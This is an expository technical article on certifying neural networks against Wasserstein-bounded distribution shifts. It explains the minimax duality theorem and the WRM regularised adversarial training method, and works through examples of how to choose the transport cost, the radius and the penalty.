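# Certifying neural networks against Wasserstein-bounded shifts: minimax and regularised adversarial training

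## What is being certified, and against what

Distributionally robust training fits a machine-learning model to perform acceptably on a whole family of data distributions, not only the one that supplied its training examples. In the work described here, the family contains every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the original, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. A certificate is a computed upper limit on the model's loss across the entire family. It holds for any shift within the family, whether an attacker or a change of camera causes it.

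Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the general idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. The version for neural networks took shape in three papers written at about the same time in 2017. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, gave a training method and a certificate. Staib and Jegelka (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, connected the idea to the defences that practitioners already used. Lee and Raginsky (2017), in *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances*, worked out how well a model chosen this way from a finite sample performs on the distribution that produced the sample.

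### Loss, data and the pointwise adversary

An example z is a pair: an input x, such as an image, and its label y. A model with parameters θ (the weights of a network) has a loss ℓ(θ; z) on that example, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The goal is a low expected loss, which is the average of ℓ over the population P₀ that the data come from. The developer can't observe P₀, only n examples drawn from it. The empirical distribution P̂ₙ gives each of these a weight of 1/n, and ordinary training minimises the average loss under P̂ₙ. This works if P̂ₙ resembles P₀ and the data the model is used on also come from P₀.

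The second condition often fails. One kind of failure, known since about 2013, is the adversarial example, an image altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network misclassify it. The standard defence, adversarial training, replaces each training input with a nearby version on which the loss is as high as the developer can make it, then fits the model to those versions. Staib and Jegelka call the imagined opponent a pointwise adversary. It can move each input separately, anywhere within a fixed distance ε.

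A uniform limit of this kind is convenient but slightly unrealistic. In *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2023) point out that lighting and weather alter some images much more than others, and that an attacker may put more effort into some inputs than others. Describing these shifts requires a limit on the change to the dataset as a whole.

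### The Wasserstein distance

The adversary's budget is defined using a transport cost c(z, z'), the cost of moving a data point from z' to z. It is never negative, and it is zero when the point doesn't move. Sinha and colleagues typically use the squared distance between the two inputs. When they want the adversary to change only the inputs, they also set the cost of changing a label to infinity, so a picture of a cat may change but keeps the label "cat".

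A coupling of two distributions P and Q is a joint distribution over pairs (Z, Z') in which Z, taken alone, follows P and Z', taken alone, follows Q. Kuhn and colleagues picture P and Q as two piles of sand. A coupling is then a set of instructions for reshaping pile Q into pile P, stating how much sand goes from each place to each other place. Every such plan has an average cost, and the Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest one:

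W(P, Q) = inf over couplings M of E_M[c(Z, Z')]

Here "inf" means the lowest value that any coupling can reach or approach, and E_M is the average under the coupling M. The Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around P₀ contains every distribution P with W(P, P₀) ≤ ρ.

When c is a distance raised to a power p, many authors take the p-th root of the transport cost to put it back in units of distance. Papers therefore give the size of a ball either as a radius ρ in units of cost or as a radius r = ρ^(1/p) in units of distance. Sinha and colleagues use ρ, while Lee and Raginsky use r, as do Staib and Jegelka. With squared distance as the cost, ρ = 0.01 and r = 0.1 describe the same ball, so comparisons between papers are easy to misread.

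### Ten points and a budget of 0.1

Suppose there are ten data points, each with a weight of one tenth, the cost is distance, and the radius is 0.1. The adversary may move the points by an average of at most 0.1, so the ten distances may total at most 1.0. It can move every point by 0.1, or move one point by 1.0 and leave the other nine in place. A pointwise limit of 0.1 would forbid the second option.

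The difference can decide whether a model looks safe. Suppose the model classifies all ten points correctly, with three of them 0.3 from its decision boundary and the other seven much farther away. A pointwise adversary with a limit of 0.1 cannot change any prediction. The distributional adversary can move all three nearby points across the boundary, a total distance of 0.9, which raises the error rate from zero to at least 30 per cent.

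How unevenly the adversary can move the points depends on p, the order of the Wasserstein distance. If p is 2 and r stays at 0.1, the squared distances moved by the ten points can sum to at most 0.1. A single point can then move at most about 0.32, and only one of the three vulnerable points can be moved entirely across the boundary. In general, one point out of n can move up to r times n to the power 1/p. With 50,000 training images, p = 1 and the same r, that is 5,000, far enough to turn one image into any other, though that image contributes only 1/50,000 of the average loss. As p grows, the maximum distance for a single point shrinks towards r, and in the limit the distributional adversary becomes the pointwise one.

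Staib and Jegelka prove that, at equal radius, the distributional adversary is always at least as strong as the pointwise one. If no point moves farther than ε, the average of the distances' p-th powers is at most ε to the power p, so anything a pointwise adversary produces lies in the Wasserstein ball. A bound on the worst-case loss over the ball therefore also holds against the pointwise adversary, though a bound derived specifically for that adversary could be tighter.

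Strictly, the definition also lets the adversary split a point's weight among different places. This matters little in a large dataset. For a loss whose rate of change is at most L, Staib and Jegelka show that forbidding splits lowers the worst-case loss by at most LD/n, where D is the farthest any one point can move.

### Choosing a model for the worst case

The robust learner solves a minimax problem:

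minimise over θ: sup over P with W(P, P₀) ≤ ρ of E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)]

The inner quantity is the worst-case loss, which is the highest expected loss over the ball. Since P₀ is unknown, the learner in practice centres the ball on P̂ₙ. The ball still contains infinitely many distributions to search. WRM, the training method of Sinha and colleagues, relies on a duality theorem that replaces this search with a separate one around each example.

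Lee and Raginsky give a small example of where the minimax criterion is useful. The data are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, although values up to 2 are possible. The learner chooses between the hypothesis f₀, which has a loss of 1 everywhere, and the hypothesis f₁, which has a loss of 0 below 1 and a large loss α from 1 upwards. Ordinary training always picks f₁, because its average loss on the data is 0 and that of f₀ is 1. More data of the same kind would not help, because the loss of f₁ jumps to α just outside the region that the data come from.

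An adversary can now shift the distribution within a radius r, measured as probability mass times the distance it moves. The most efficient way to raise the loss of f₁ is to move the probability nearest the edge up to 1. Moving all the probability in a strip of width s uses s²/2 of the radius, so a radius r allows a strip of width √(2r), and the worst-case loss of f₁ is α√(2r). For α = 100 and r = 0.01, that is about 14, compared with 1 for f₀. Minimax training selects f₀ once r exceeds 1/(2α²), which is 0.00005 for this α.

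That calculation assumes that the learner knows the population. With a finite sample, even a learner with only two hypotheses can choose one that is robust on the sample but not on the population, because the adversary can push only the observed points, and the largest may lie some way short of the edge. Lee and Raginsky calculate that, over the range of radii where the example is interesting, the learner picks the brittle f₁ with probability (1 − αr)ⁿ. For α = 100 and r = 0.001, where the true worst-case loss of f₁ is about 4.5, the chance of the wrong choice is about 35 per cent with ten examples and half a per cent with fifty.

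If the data in this example never drift, f₁ was the better choice, and the learner who took f₀ has accepted a loss of 1 without any benefit. Minimax training therefore makes sense only to the extent that the radius describes shifts that might really happen.

### Why not Kullback-Leibler divergence?

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a more familiar way to compare distributions in machine learning, is the average under P of the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that P and Q assign. Kuhn and colleagues explain that a ball built from this divergence holds only distributions that are absolutely continuous with respect to its centre, which means that an event with probability zero at the centre has probability zero everywhere in the ball. A ball around P̂ₙ therefore contains only reweightings of the n examples, and none of them gives any probability to an altered image.

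In Lee and Raginsky's example, the uniform distribution gives no probability to the interval from 1 to 2, so the worst-case loss of f₁ over a Kullback-Leibler ball of any radius is 0. The minimax learner would therefore pick the brittle hypothesis, as the ordinary learner does. Similarly, if the adversary moves each of the ten points by 0.1 to a place where there was no point before, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original distribution is infinite, while the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.1.

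Swapping the two arguments of the divergence does not fix this. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, observe that the swapped version, known as Burg entropy, has roughly the opposite fault. It lets a share of the probability move to any region, and the size of that share depends on the radius but not on how far away the region is. A Wasserstein ball also lets probability move to unseen points, but it limits how much can move according to the distance. If the ball has radius r and is defined using plain distance, a probability of m can move up to r/m, so a lot of probability can move a short way or a little can move far.

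Kullback-Leibler balls are unsuitable for perturbed inputs, but they work for shifts that only reweight the data, such as a hospital seeing the same kinds of patient in different proportions. Sinha and colleagues accept that divergences of this family are effective when the set of possible data points is fixed.

### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate of this kind is a number computed from the model and the data, with a proof that the expected loss does not exceed it for any distribution in the ball. Some methods instead certify a lower bound on accuracy. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) note in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* that each attack gives an upper bound on accuracy under attack, because a stronger attack might push it lower. A valid certificate holds against every attack within the radius.

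Kumar and colleagues can compute their certificate without measuring the distance to any shifted dataset, but to rely on it, a user still needs some reason to think that future data will lie inside the Wasserstein ball. An infinite transport cost for label changes narrows the guarantee further, since it excludes any shift in which the correct label for a given input changes.

The guarantee also covers only average performance. If a model has a certified accuracy of 90 per cent over the ball, the adversary can still choose which tenth of the cases go wrong, so the guarantee does not protect a person whose scan or loan application is in that tenth.

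The certificate's scope also depends on the centre of the ball. If the centre is a fixed set of test examples, the certificate covers only perturbations of those examples. If the centre is P₀, the certificate covers unseen data, but it must include an allowance for sampling error and holds only with high probability over the draw of the sample. Sinha and colleagues compute this allowance from covering numbers, which measure how rich the class of models is, and acknowledge that the resulting bounds may be too large for practical use where security is critical. They offer rigorous guarantees only for "small to moderate" amounts of robustness.

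### Moving the dataset, or moving pixels

The phrase "Wasserstein perturbation" has a second meaning in this literature. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) treats a single image as the distribution. It scales the pixel intensities to sum to one, treats them as mass spread over a grid, and measures a perturbation by how much mass moves and how far. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is a small change on this measure, although it may change many pixel values completely. A radius of 0.1 allows the adversary to move 10 per cent of the image's mass by one pixel. Within that radius, the paper's attack cut the accuracy of a standard classifier on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs, from 94.7 to 3 per cent. Adversarial training raised accuracy under the attack to 76 per cent, but without a guarantee against stronger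 attacks.

*Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) gave the first certified defence against this threat. The method adds random noise to the flows of mass between neighbouring pixels and takes the classifier's most frequent prediction over thousands of noisy copies of an image. Averaging limits how fast each class's share of the predictions can change as mass moves. The method uses the most frequent class's share to calculate, at 95 per cent confidence, a radius within which no rearrangement of that image's mass can change the final prediction.

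This guarantee applies to one image, and each image has its own fixed budget. The adversary is in effect a pointwise one with an unusual measure of distance. In the work of Sinha and colleagues, the distribution is the one that generates whole images, and the adversary divides a single average budget among them. Wong and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues both draw this distinction. The 0.1 in the pixel attack and the 0.1 in the ten-point example therefore measure different things. The two ideas can be combined by using the pixel-level Wasserstein distance between two images as the transport cost c. The adversary would then move mass within each image and decide how much of the shared budget each image gets.

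## Turning the worst distribution into a penalty on each example

Computing the worst-case loss directly means searching the whole Wasserstein ball. To specify one distribution in it, a developer must assign a probability to every possible data point. Kuhn and colleagues call this search "nature's subproblem", an optimisation over infinitely many variables with only finitely many constraints. Rounding the data to a finite grid hardly helps, because there are about 10^1888 possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, still describes computing the worst-case loss as intractable in general.

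The problem is difficult partly because the examples share one budget. Against a pointwise adversary, the developer can look for the worst version of each example separately. With a shared average budget, how far the adversary should move one image depends on what it could achieve by using the same budget on other images. A duality theorem removes this dependence by replacing the limit on average movement with a fixed penalty γ per unit of transport. The adversary can then decide how far to move each example separately.

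### The duality theorem

Let Q be the centre of the ball, either P̂ₙ or P₀, and leave the model's parameters θ out of the notation for now. The robust surrogate of an example z₀ is the highest loss that the adversary can reach from z₀, net of the cost of getting there:

φγ(z₀) = sup over z of {ℓ(z) − γ c(z, z₀)}

It is never lower than the ordinary loss ℓ(z₀), because staying put is free, and it can only fall as γ rises. The theorem states that, for every ρ > 0,

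sup over P with W(P, Q) ≤ ρ of E_P[ℓ(Z)] = min over γ ≥ 0 of {γρ + E_Q[φγ(Z)]}

The right side replaces the left side's search over distributions with a search over a single number γ, and Q is the only distribution that remains. If Q is the empirical distribution, evaluating the right side at a given γ takes n separate searches, one around each example.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose a data point can take only K values. The adversary's plan is then a table with n rows and K columns, where each entry is the probability moved from one example to one value. Each row must add up to 1/n, and the total transport cost must not exceed ρ. The column sums are not fixed in advance, because the adversary chooses the final distribution. *Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) starts its proof of the finite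 case from such a table.

The objective and constraints are linear in the entries, so this is a linear program with nK unknowns and n + 1 constraints. Its dual has n + 1 unknowns, one per constraint. One is γ, the multiplier on the budget constraint. The others are φ₁ to φₙ, one per example, and each φᵢ must be at least ℓ(z) − γ c(z, zᵢ) for every z. The dual minimises γρ plus the average of the φᵢ, so each φᵢ takes the smallest value its constraints allow, which is the robust surrogate.

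### The right side is never too low

Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, prove this half in a few lines. Take any P in the ball and any γ ≥ 0. Let M be the cheapest coupling of P and Q, so that Z follows P, Z' follows Q and the average cost E_M[c(Z, Z')] is at most ρ. Then:

1. E_P[ℓ(Z)] = E_M[ℓ(Z)], because Z follows P under M.
2. This equals E_M[ℓ(Z) − γ c(Z, Z')] + γ E_M[c(Z, Z')], which subtracts the cost term and adds it back.
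3. This is at most E_M[φγ(Z')] + γ E_M[c(Z, Z')], because φγ(Z') is the highest value that ℓ(z) − γ c(z, Z') reaches for any z.
4. This is at most E_M[φγ(Z')] + γρ, because the coupling costs no more than ρ.
5. This equals E_Q[φγ(Z)] + γρ, because Z' follows Q.

The argument holds for every P in the ball and every γ, so the largest value of the left side is at most the smallest value of the right side.

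A certificate needs only this half of the theorem, because every γ gives a valid bound. A poor choice just makes the bound loose. The weak point in practice is step 3, which requires the true maximum around each example. If a numerical search stops at a lower local maximum, the computed surrogate is too small and the result may not be a valid bound.

### The right side is never too high

The other half shows that the bound equals the worst-case loss at the best γ. *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) gives a short proof that treats the worst-case loss as a function L(ρ) of the radius. This function is concave, meaning that each extra unit of radius raises the loss by no more than the one before. To see why, take one distribution at cost ρ₁ and another at cost ρ₂. An equal mixture costs at most the average of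 ρ₁ and ρ₂, and its loss is the average of their losses. So L at the midpoint is at least the average of L(ρ₁) and L(ρ₂).

The straight lines that lie above a concave curve and touch it fully determine the curve. The lowest line of slope γ that stays above L meets the vertical axis at the highest value of L(ρ) − γρ over all ρ. This equals the highest value of E_P[ℓ(Z)] − γW(P, Q) over all distributions P, which penalises transport instead of limiting it. At any ρ > 0, the lowest of these lines has height L(ρ). Zhang and colleagues make this argument by applying the Legendre transform twice.

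It remains to show that the penalised problem has the value E_Q[φγ(Z)]. The problem does not limit total transport, so the adversary can move each example to its own best destination, and the maximum average equals the average of the individual maxima. For a finite sample, this completes the proof. For a continuous Q, the proof must also show that these infinitely many choices form a valid transport plan. Zhang and colleagues call the required condition the interchangeability principle, and they show that the theorem holds at every positive radius if and only if the principle holds for every positive γ.

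### Who proved it, and under what conditions

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, and Zhao and Guan, had already proved versions of this theorem for empirical distributions with plain distance as the cost. Blanchet and Murthy posted the general theorem in April 2016, and Gao and Kleywegt independently posted it a few days later in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*. Both papers allow any centre Q, including a continuous one.

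Blanchet and Murthy assume that the loss has a finite average under Q and is upper semicontinuous, which roughly means that it takes the higher value wherever it jumps. The cost must be lower semicontinuous, which roughly means that it takes the lower value wherever it jumps, and it must be zero only when a point stays where it is. Gao and Kleywegt restrict the cost to a power of a distance. Zhang and colleagues drop the continuity conditions and let the cost be infinite, which covers a ban on changing labels. Sinha and colleagues state the theorem for a continuous loss and a continuous cost. This is enough for a network with the usual training loss and squared distance.

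The theorem excludes ρ = 0 because its two sides can differ there. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a loss that is 0 at one point and 1 everywhere else, with all the data at that point. The worst-case loss is 0 at radius zero but 1 at any positive radius, because moving the data even slightly raises the loss to 1. The right side of the theorem is 1 even at ρ = 0.

Both sides can also be infinite. Suppose the loss is z² and the cost is plain distance. The adversary can move a small share s of the probability a distance of ρ/s. This uses the whole budget ρ and adds about ρ²/s to the expected loss, which grows without limit as s shrinks. Blanchet and Murthy show that this happens whenever the loss outgrows the cost. If both grow linearly, whether the worst case is finite depends on their rates, so *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets*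 (2026) treats that case separately. Pixel values have fixed limits, so the worst-case expectation of a continuous loss on images is finite.

### A quadratic example

Let the data be single numbers with mean square m, let the loss be z² and let the cost be (z − z₀)². To find the surrogate, the adversary maximises

z² − γ(z − z₀)²

Setting the derivative 2z − 2γ(z − z₀) to zero gives z = γz₀/(γ − 1). This is a maximum only if the second derivative, 2 − 2γ, is negative, so γ must be above 1. The point then moves by z₀/(γ − 1), and substituting this back gives

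φγ(z₀) = γ²z₀²/(γ − 1)² − γz₀²/(γ − 1)² = γz₀²/(γ − 1)

If γ is below 1, the loss grows faster than the penalty for moving, so the surrogate is infinite. At γ = 1 the squared terms cancel and leave 2zz₀ − z₀², which is still unbounded unless z₀ is zero.

For γ above 1, the average surrogate is γm/(γ − 1), or m + m/(γ − 1). The quantity to minimise is therefore

γρ + m + m/(γ − 1)

Its derivative, ρ − m/(γ − 1)², is zero at γ = 1 + √(m/ρ). Substituting this value gives ρ + √(mρ) + m + √(mρ), so the worst-case loss is (√m + √ρ)². With m = 1 and ρ = 0.04, the best γ is 6 and the worst-case loss is 1.44, compared with an ordinary loss of 1.

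We can check the answer without duality. The square root of m is the root-mean-square distance of the data from zero. A plan with an average squared movement of ρ can raise that distance by at most √ρ, here from 1 to 1.2, so the mean square can rise to at most 1.2² = 1.44. The adversary reaches this limit by multiplying every value by 1.2. Zhang and colleagues derive a formula of the same form for the variance of an investment portfolio's loss.

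Large values move farther than small ones because the loss is steeper at large values. Suppose half the data sit at 0 and half at √2, which still gives m = 1. A pointwise adversary who can move each point by 0.2 raises the loss to about 1.32. The distributional adversary leaves the points at 0 alone and uses its whole budget to move the others, which raises the loss to 1.44.

### Fixing the radius or fixing the price

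The theorem allows two ways to set up training. One is to fix ρ and let γ adjust, which keeps the amount of protection constant. But the best γ then changes as the model's parameters θ change. A large ρ also calls for a low γ, and at a low γ the function being maximised around each example may have many peaks.

Sinha and colleagues therefore give up on a prescribed ρ. They fix γ and minimise the average surrogate, which by the argument above equals

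sup over P of {E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)] − γW(P, P̂ₙ)}

If the loss is smooth and γ is large enough, each search has a single peak, and their training method depends on this. The developer no longer chooses the radius directly but reads it off afterwards. Let z*(z₀) be the point that attains the surrogate for the example z₀. The achieved radius is the average cost of these moves:

ρ̂ = E_Q[c(z*(Z), Z)]

In the quadratic example, a point moves by z₀/(γ − 1), so the achieved radius is m/(γ − 1)². With m = 1 and γ = 2, every point doubles, the achieved radius is 1, and the worst-case loss at that radius is 4.

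### Why the bound is tight at the achieved radius

Let P* be the distribution that results when every example moves to its z*. By the definition of the surrogate, the loss at z* equals the surrogate plus γ times the cost of the move. Averaging over the examples gives

E_P*[ℓ(Z)] = E_Q[φγ(Z)] + γρ̂

The average transport cost of the moves is ρ̂, so P* lies in the ball of radius ρ̂, and the worst-case loss over that ball is at least the expected loss under P*. The five-line proof shows that it can't be larger, so the two losses are equal and P* is a worst distribution in the ball.

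At another radius, the same γ still gives a valid bound, but usually a loose one. For γ = 2 the bound in the quadratic example is 2ρ + 2, a straight line that touches the curve (1 + √ρ)² at ρ = 1 and lies above it everywhere else. With m = 1, four choices of γ give:

| Price γ | Each point moves to | Achieved radius | Worst-case loss at that radius | Bound at ρ = 0.04 (true value 1.44) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
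| 2 | 2z₀ | 1 | 4 | 2.08 |
| 3 | 1.5z₀ | 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.62 |
| 6 | 1.2z₀ | 0.04 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 11 | 1.1z₀ | 0.01 | 1.21 | 1.54 |

Gao and Kleywegt use this correspondence to prove the harder half of the theorem. A small increase in γ lowers each surrogate at a rate equal to the transport cost of that example's move. At the best γ for a given ρ, the derivative of γρ + E_Q[φγ(Z)] with respect to γ is zero, so the average cost of the moves equals ρ. If some examples have several equally good destinations, the derivative can jump past zero. The adversary then mixes nearer and farther destinations so that the average cost is still ρ. Gao and Kleywegt show that if a worst distribution exists for n examples, one can be built by splitting at most one example, which gives at most n + 1 points.

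Such ties occur in the earlier example of ten correctly classified points, where the cost is distance, ρ is 0.1 and three points lie 0.3 from the decision boundary. Suppose the other seven lie at a distance of 1, and the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, with points on the boundary counted as errors. Blanchet and Murthy show that the surrogate for such a loss is 1 minus γ times the distance to the error region, or zero if that is negative. At γ = 1, the surrogate is 0.7 for the three nearby points and 0 for the rest, so the bound on the error rate is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 31 per cent.

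The adversary reaches that figure by moving the three nearby points across the boundary, which uses 0.09 of the budget. It uses the remaining 0.01 to move a tenth of one distant point's weight to the boundary. At this penalty, the adversary does equally well whether it leaves the distant points in place or moves them across, so the achieved radius can be anything from 0.09 to 0.79, and the bound is tight over that range.

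The achieved radius also depends on the model. If the loss in the quadratic example is az² instead of z², it becomes a²m/(γ − a)². With m = 1 and γ = 2, the radius is about 0.11 for a = 0.5, 1 for a = 1 and 9 for a = 1.5. The flattest loss has the smallest radius because the adversary gains least from moving the data. Training that makes a model less sensitive can therefore shrink the radius at which its bound is tight, even at the same γ. To compare two models at the same level of protection, a developer has to fix a common ρ and find the best γ for each.

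## Choosing the transport cost, the radius and the penalty

Two models can be compared at the same radius only if both use the same transport cost, because the cost sets the units of the radius. So the developer has to choose the cost first. The cost depends mainly on a norm, which measures how far an input has moved, and on the exponent p, which sets how fast the cost rises with distance.

### Which changes should be cheap?

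Changing one pixel of a 28 by 28 image by 0.5 is a distance of 0.5 in both the Euclidean norm and the ∞-norm, which counts only the largest change to any pixel. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.5 is still a distance of 0.5 in the ∞-norm, but 14 in the Euclidean norm. Under an ∞-norm cost, the adversary therefore has an incentive to alter every pixel, while under a Euclidean cost it concentrates on the pixels that affect the loss most. Sinha and colleagues consider the Euclidean adversary more reasonable in most settings and train against it. They add that ∞-norm attacks with a large budget can make an image unrecognisable even to people.

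A badly chosen norm can stop the robust term from affecting which solution is optimal. For a linear loss, with plain distance as the transport cost, the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss plus the radius r times the dual norm of the coefficients, which is the most the loss can rise per unit of distance. *Multi-period Mean-Expectile Portfolio Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) applies a penalty of this kind to investment portfolios. If the ∞-norm measures changes in asset returns, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute portfolio weights. That sum is 1 for every portfolio without short positions, so the robust term adds the same amount to all of them and cannot affect the choice between them. Under the Euclidean norm, the dual norm would be 1 for a portfolio with a single asset and about 0.71 for an equal split between two, which favours diversification.

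### The exponent

The pointwise adversary (the limit p = ∞) is the weakest at a given distance radius r. Chu notes that lowering p never weakens the adversary. For example, the average distance moved is at most the root-mean-square distance, so any shift within the radius at p = 2 is also within it at p = 1.

The exponent p matters most when a few examples are much more sensitive than the rest. Suppose the loss rises by 1 per unit of distance for nine examples out of ten and by 10 for the tenth, and r is 0.1. The pointwise adversary moves every example by 0.1 and raises the average loss by 0.19. At p = 2, the adversary moves the sensitive example by about 0.30 and the others by 0.03, which raises the average loss by 0.33. At p = 1, it moves only the sensitive example, by a distance of 1, and the average loss rises by 1. A certificate for p = 1 therefore covers more shifts, but the steepest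 slope anywhere in the data can dominate it.

The choice is narrower for WRM, which needs a strongly convex cost, meaning one that curves upwards at least as fast as some quadratic in every direction. Squared Euclidean distance qualifies, but unsquared distance does not. It grows linearly along any straight line from the starting point, so subtracting it can't cancel any upward curvature of the loss along that line. The squared ∞-norm doesn't qualify either, because once one pixel has moved by 0.3, moving any other pixel by up to 0.3 adds nothing to the cost. Sinha and colleagues have no convergence guarantee for that cost and use a heuristic instead.

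### Forbidden moves and other spaces

The infinite cost for changing a label restricts the adversary to changing the inputs, which Aolaritei, Shafiee and Dörfler (2022) describe as covariate shift in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation in High Dimensions*. The cost can also be finite. In Lee and Raginsky's example, changing a label has a transport cost of 1, the same as moving the input by one unit. With p = 1 and r = 0.05, the adversary can then flip up to 5 per cent of the labels, which may suit a dataset with labelling errors.

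An infinite cost can also rule out changes to part of an image. If the threat is a sticker on a road sign, the developer can forbid changes outside a small region and measure distance only within it. Sinha and colleagues mention this variant, and their duality argument covers it.

The distance between pixel values sometimes poorly reflects how different two images look. Raising the brightness of all 784 pixels by 0.1 moves an image 2.8 in the Euclidean norm, though a person would hardly call the change large. Kumar and colleagues instead measure some shifts by the size of the transformation, such as a change of hue or brightness, so the guarantee covers only that transformation.

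Another option is to measure distance between features, the numbers that a trained network computes from an image. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) trains a linear classifier on 512 features from a fixed network while an adversary perturbs those features. This is much easier than perturbing the pixels of a deep network, but the guarantee is harder to interpret, since some feature vectors may not correspond to any image. To turn this into a guarantee about pixels, the developer needs a bound K on how far the features can move per unit of pixel distance. A feature radius of r then covers a pixel radius of r/K.

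### A radius for an expected shift

If the developer expects the data to change, the radius should be at least the distance between the training distribution and the one the model will be used on. Lee and Raginsky estimate this distance in a case where the learner has labelled examples from a source and unlabelled ones from a target, and an unknown transformation has changed the inputs but not how labels depend on them. They compute the estimate from the two sets of inputs alone and use it as the radius.

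If the loss has a Lipschitz constant L, the worst-case loss over the ball exceeds the loss on any distribution in it by at most 2Lr, because any two distributions in the ball are at most 2r apart. With L = 2 and r = 0.1, the certificate overstates the loss on the target by at most 0.4, which may still be a lot for a loss that is normally about 0.1.

This kind of radius should not shrink as the training set grows, because adding more photographs from the old camera does not reduce the distance between the old camera's photographs and the new camera's.

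### A radius for sampling error

A radius can also allow for the difference between the n training examples and the population they came from. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, choose it so that the ball around P̂ₙ contains P₀ with probability at least 1 − β. Whenever it does, the worst-case loss over the ball is an upper bound on the true expected loss, whatever model the developer chose. For p = 1, data of dimension m above 2 and a large enough n, the radius is

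r = (log(c₁/β) / (c₂n))^(1/m)

The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on m and on how light the distribution's tails are. The result requires light tails, which bounded data such as pixel values always have.

The sample size affects the radius only through the factor n^(−1/m). For the MNIST training set of handwritten digits, which has 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, that factor is about 0.986, so the full set reduces the radius by 1.4 per cent compared with a single image. The table shows how quickly the benefit of data disappears as the dimension grows.

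| Dimension m | Factor n^(−1/m) for n = 60,000 | Increase in n needed to halve the radius |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.026 | 8-fold |
| 10 | 0.33 | 1,024-fold |
| 100 | 0.90 | about 10^30-fold |
| 784 | 0.986 | about 10^236-fold |

This is the curse of dimensionality, and better constants would not remove it. A transport plan that turns P̂ₙ into P₀ has to move probability from the training images to every possible new image. For the ball to include P₀ at p = 1, its radius must therefore be at least the average distance from a new image to the nearest training image. In a space of 784 pixels that distance is large, because two people rarely write a digit in the same place with the same strokes. A ball that large also includes distributions in which the adversary has altered the training images by that distance on average, so the worst-case loss over the ball may be useless.

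Real images occupy only a small part of pixel space, so the formula may be too pessimistic. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, points out that it does not account for the dataset's geometry. If the digits effectively varied in ten dimensions, the factor would be about 0.33 instead of 0.986, still far above the 0.004 that a rate of 1/√n would give.

WRM's guarantee avoids the problem because its radius covers only the shift. A separate term covers sampling error and falls as 1/√n, whatever the dimension of the data. Aolaritei and colleagues also list results in which a distance radius of order 1/√n is enough for guarantees weaker than one that the ball contains P₀. If a developer wants one ball around P̂ₙ to cover both sampling error and a later shift, the two distance radii add up, by the triangle inequality.

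### How people set the radius in practice

Recent applied work often does not use the radius for which the guarantee is proved. Ranjan, Park and Stellato (2026), in *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization*, learn step sizes for optimisation algorithms and prove that a sufficiently large radius bounds the true average loss. The dimension in their formula grows with the square of the number of steps and is 89 for ten steps. They acknowledge that the resulting radius can be conservative, and they choose the radius for their experiments by cross-validation, which compares candidates on held-out data. *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control for Virtual Power Plants* (2026), on trading electricity from many small sources, tries radii of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 and compares robustness with profit.

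A developer can choose the radius and penalty by cross-validation without invalidating the certificate, because the bound of Sinha and colleagues holds simultaneously for every radius, penalty and set of parameters. But a radius chosen this way gives no reason to believe that the relevant distribution lies inside the ball. Cross-validation on data from the training source also tends to select the radius that works best when there is no shift, and that radius can be very small. A developer who wants protection against a move to another hospital would do better to validate on data from another hospital.

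Some recent methods use calibration to try to restore the missing assurance. Guo trains one model to predict the centre of the ball and another to predict its radius, then corrects the radius using held-out cases. This is a form of conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a margin with a known chance of being wide enough. In Guo's experiments on stock ordering and portfolios, calibration could improve reliability, but it did not automatically give smaller radii or better decisions. A margin from ordinary conformal prediction is not a substitute for a Wasserstein radius, because it controls one quantile of the quantity being predicted and does not generally ensure that the ball contains the whole distribution (*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, 2026).

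Developers can choose the radius more exactly for linear models. Aolaritei and colleagues assume independent Gaussian inputs and let the number of examples grow in proportion to the number of dimensions. The estimation error then converges to a value they can compute by optimising over at most four numbers, so a developer can compare radii without training a model at each one. However, the radius chosen this way minimises the error in estimating the true coefficients, and the theory does not apply to deep networks.

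### From a radius to a penalty

WRM uses a penalty weight γ instead of a radius, and the smoothness of the loss sets a minimum value for γ. If the gradient of the loss has Lipschitz constant M, the loss curves upwards at a rate of at most M in any direction, while the penalty, γ times the squared Euclidean distance, curves upwards at 2γ. When γ exceeds M/2, the loss minus the penalty curves downwards everywhere and has a single peak, so gradient ascent finds the worst perturbation. Sinha and colleagues write the threshold as M because they scale the cost differently. In the earlier quadratic example M is 2, which gives the threshold of 1 found there.

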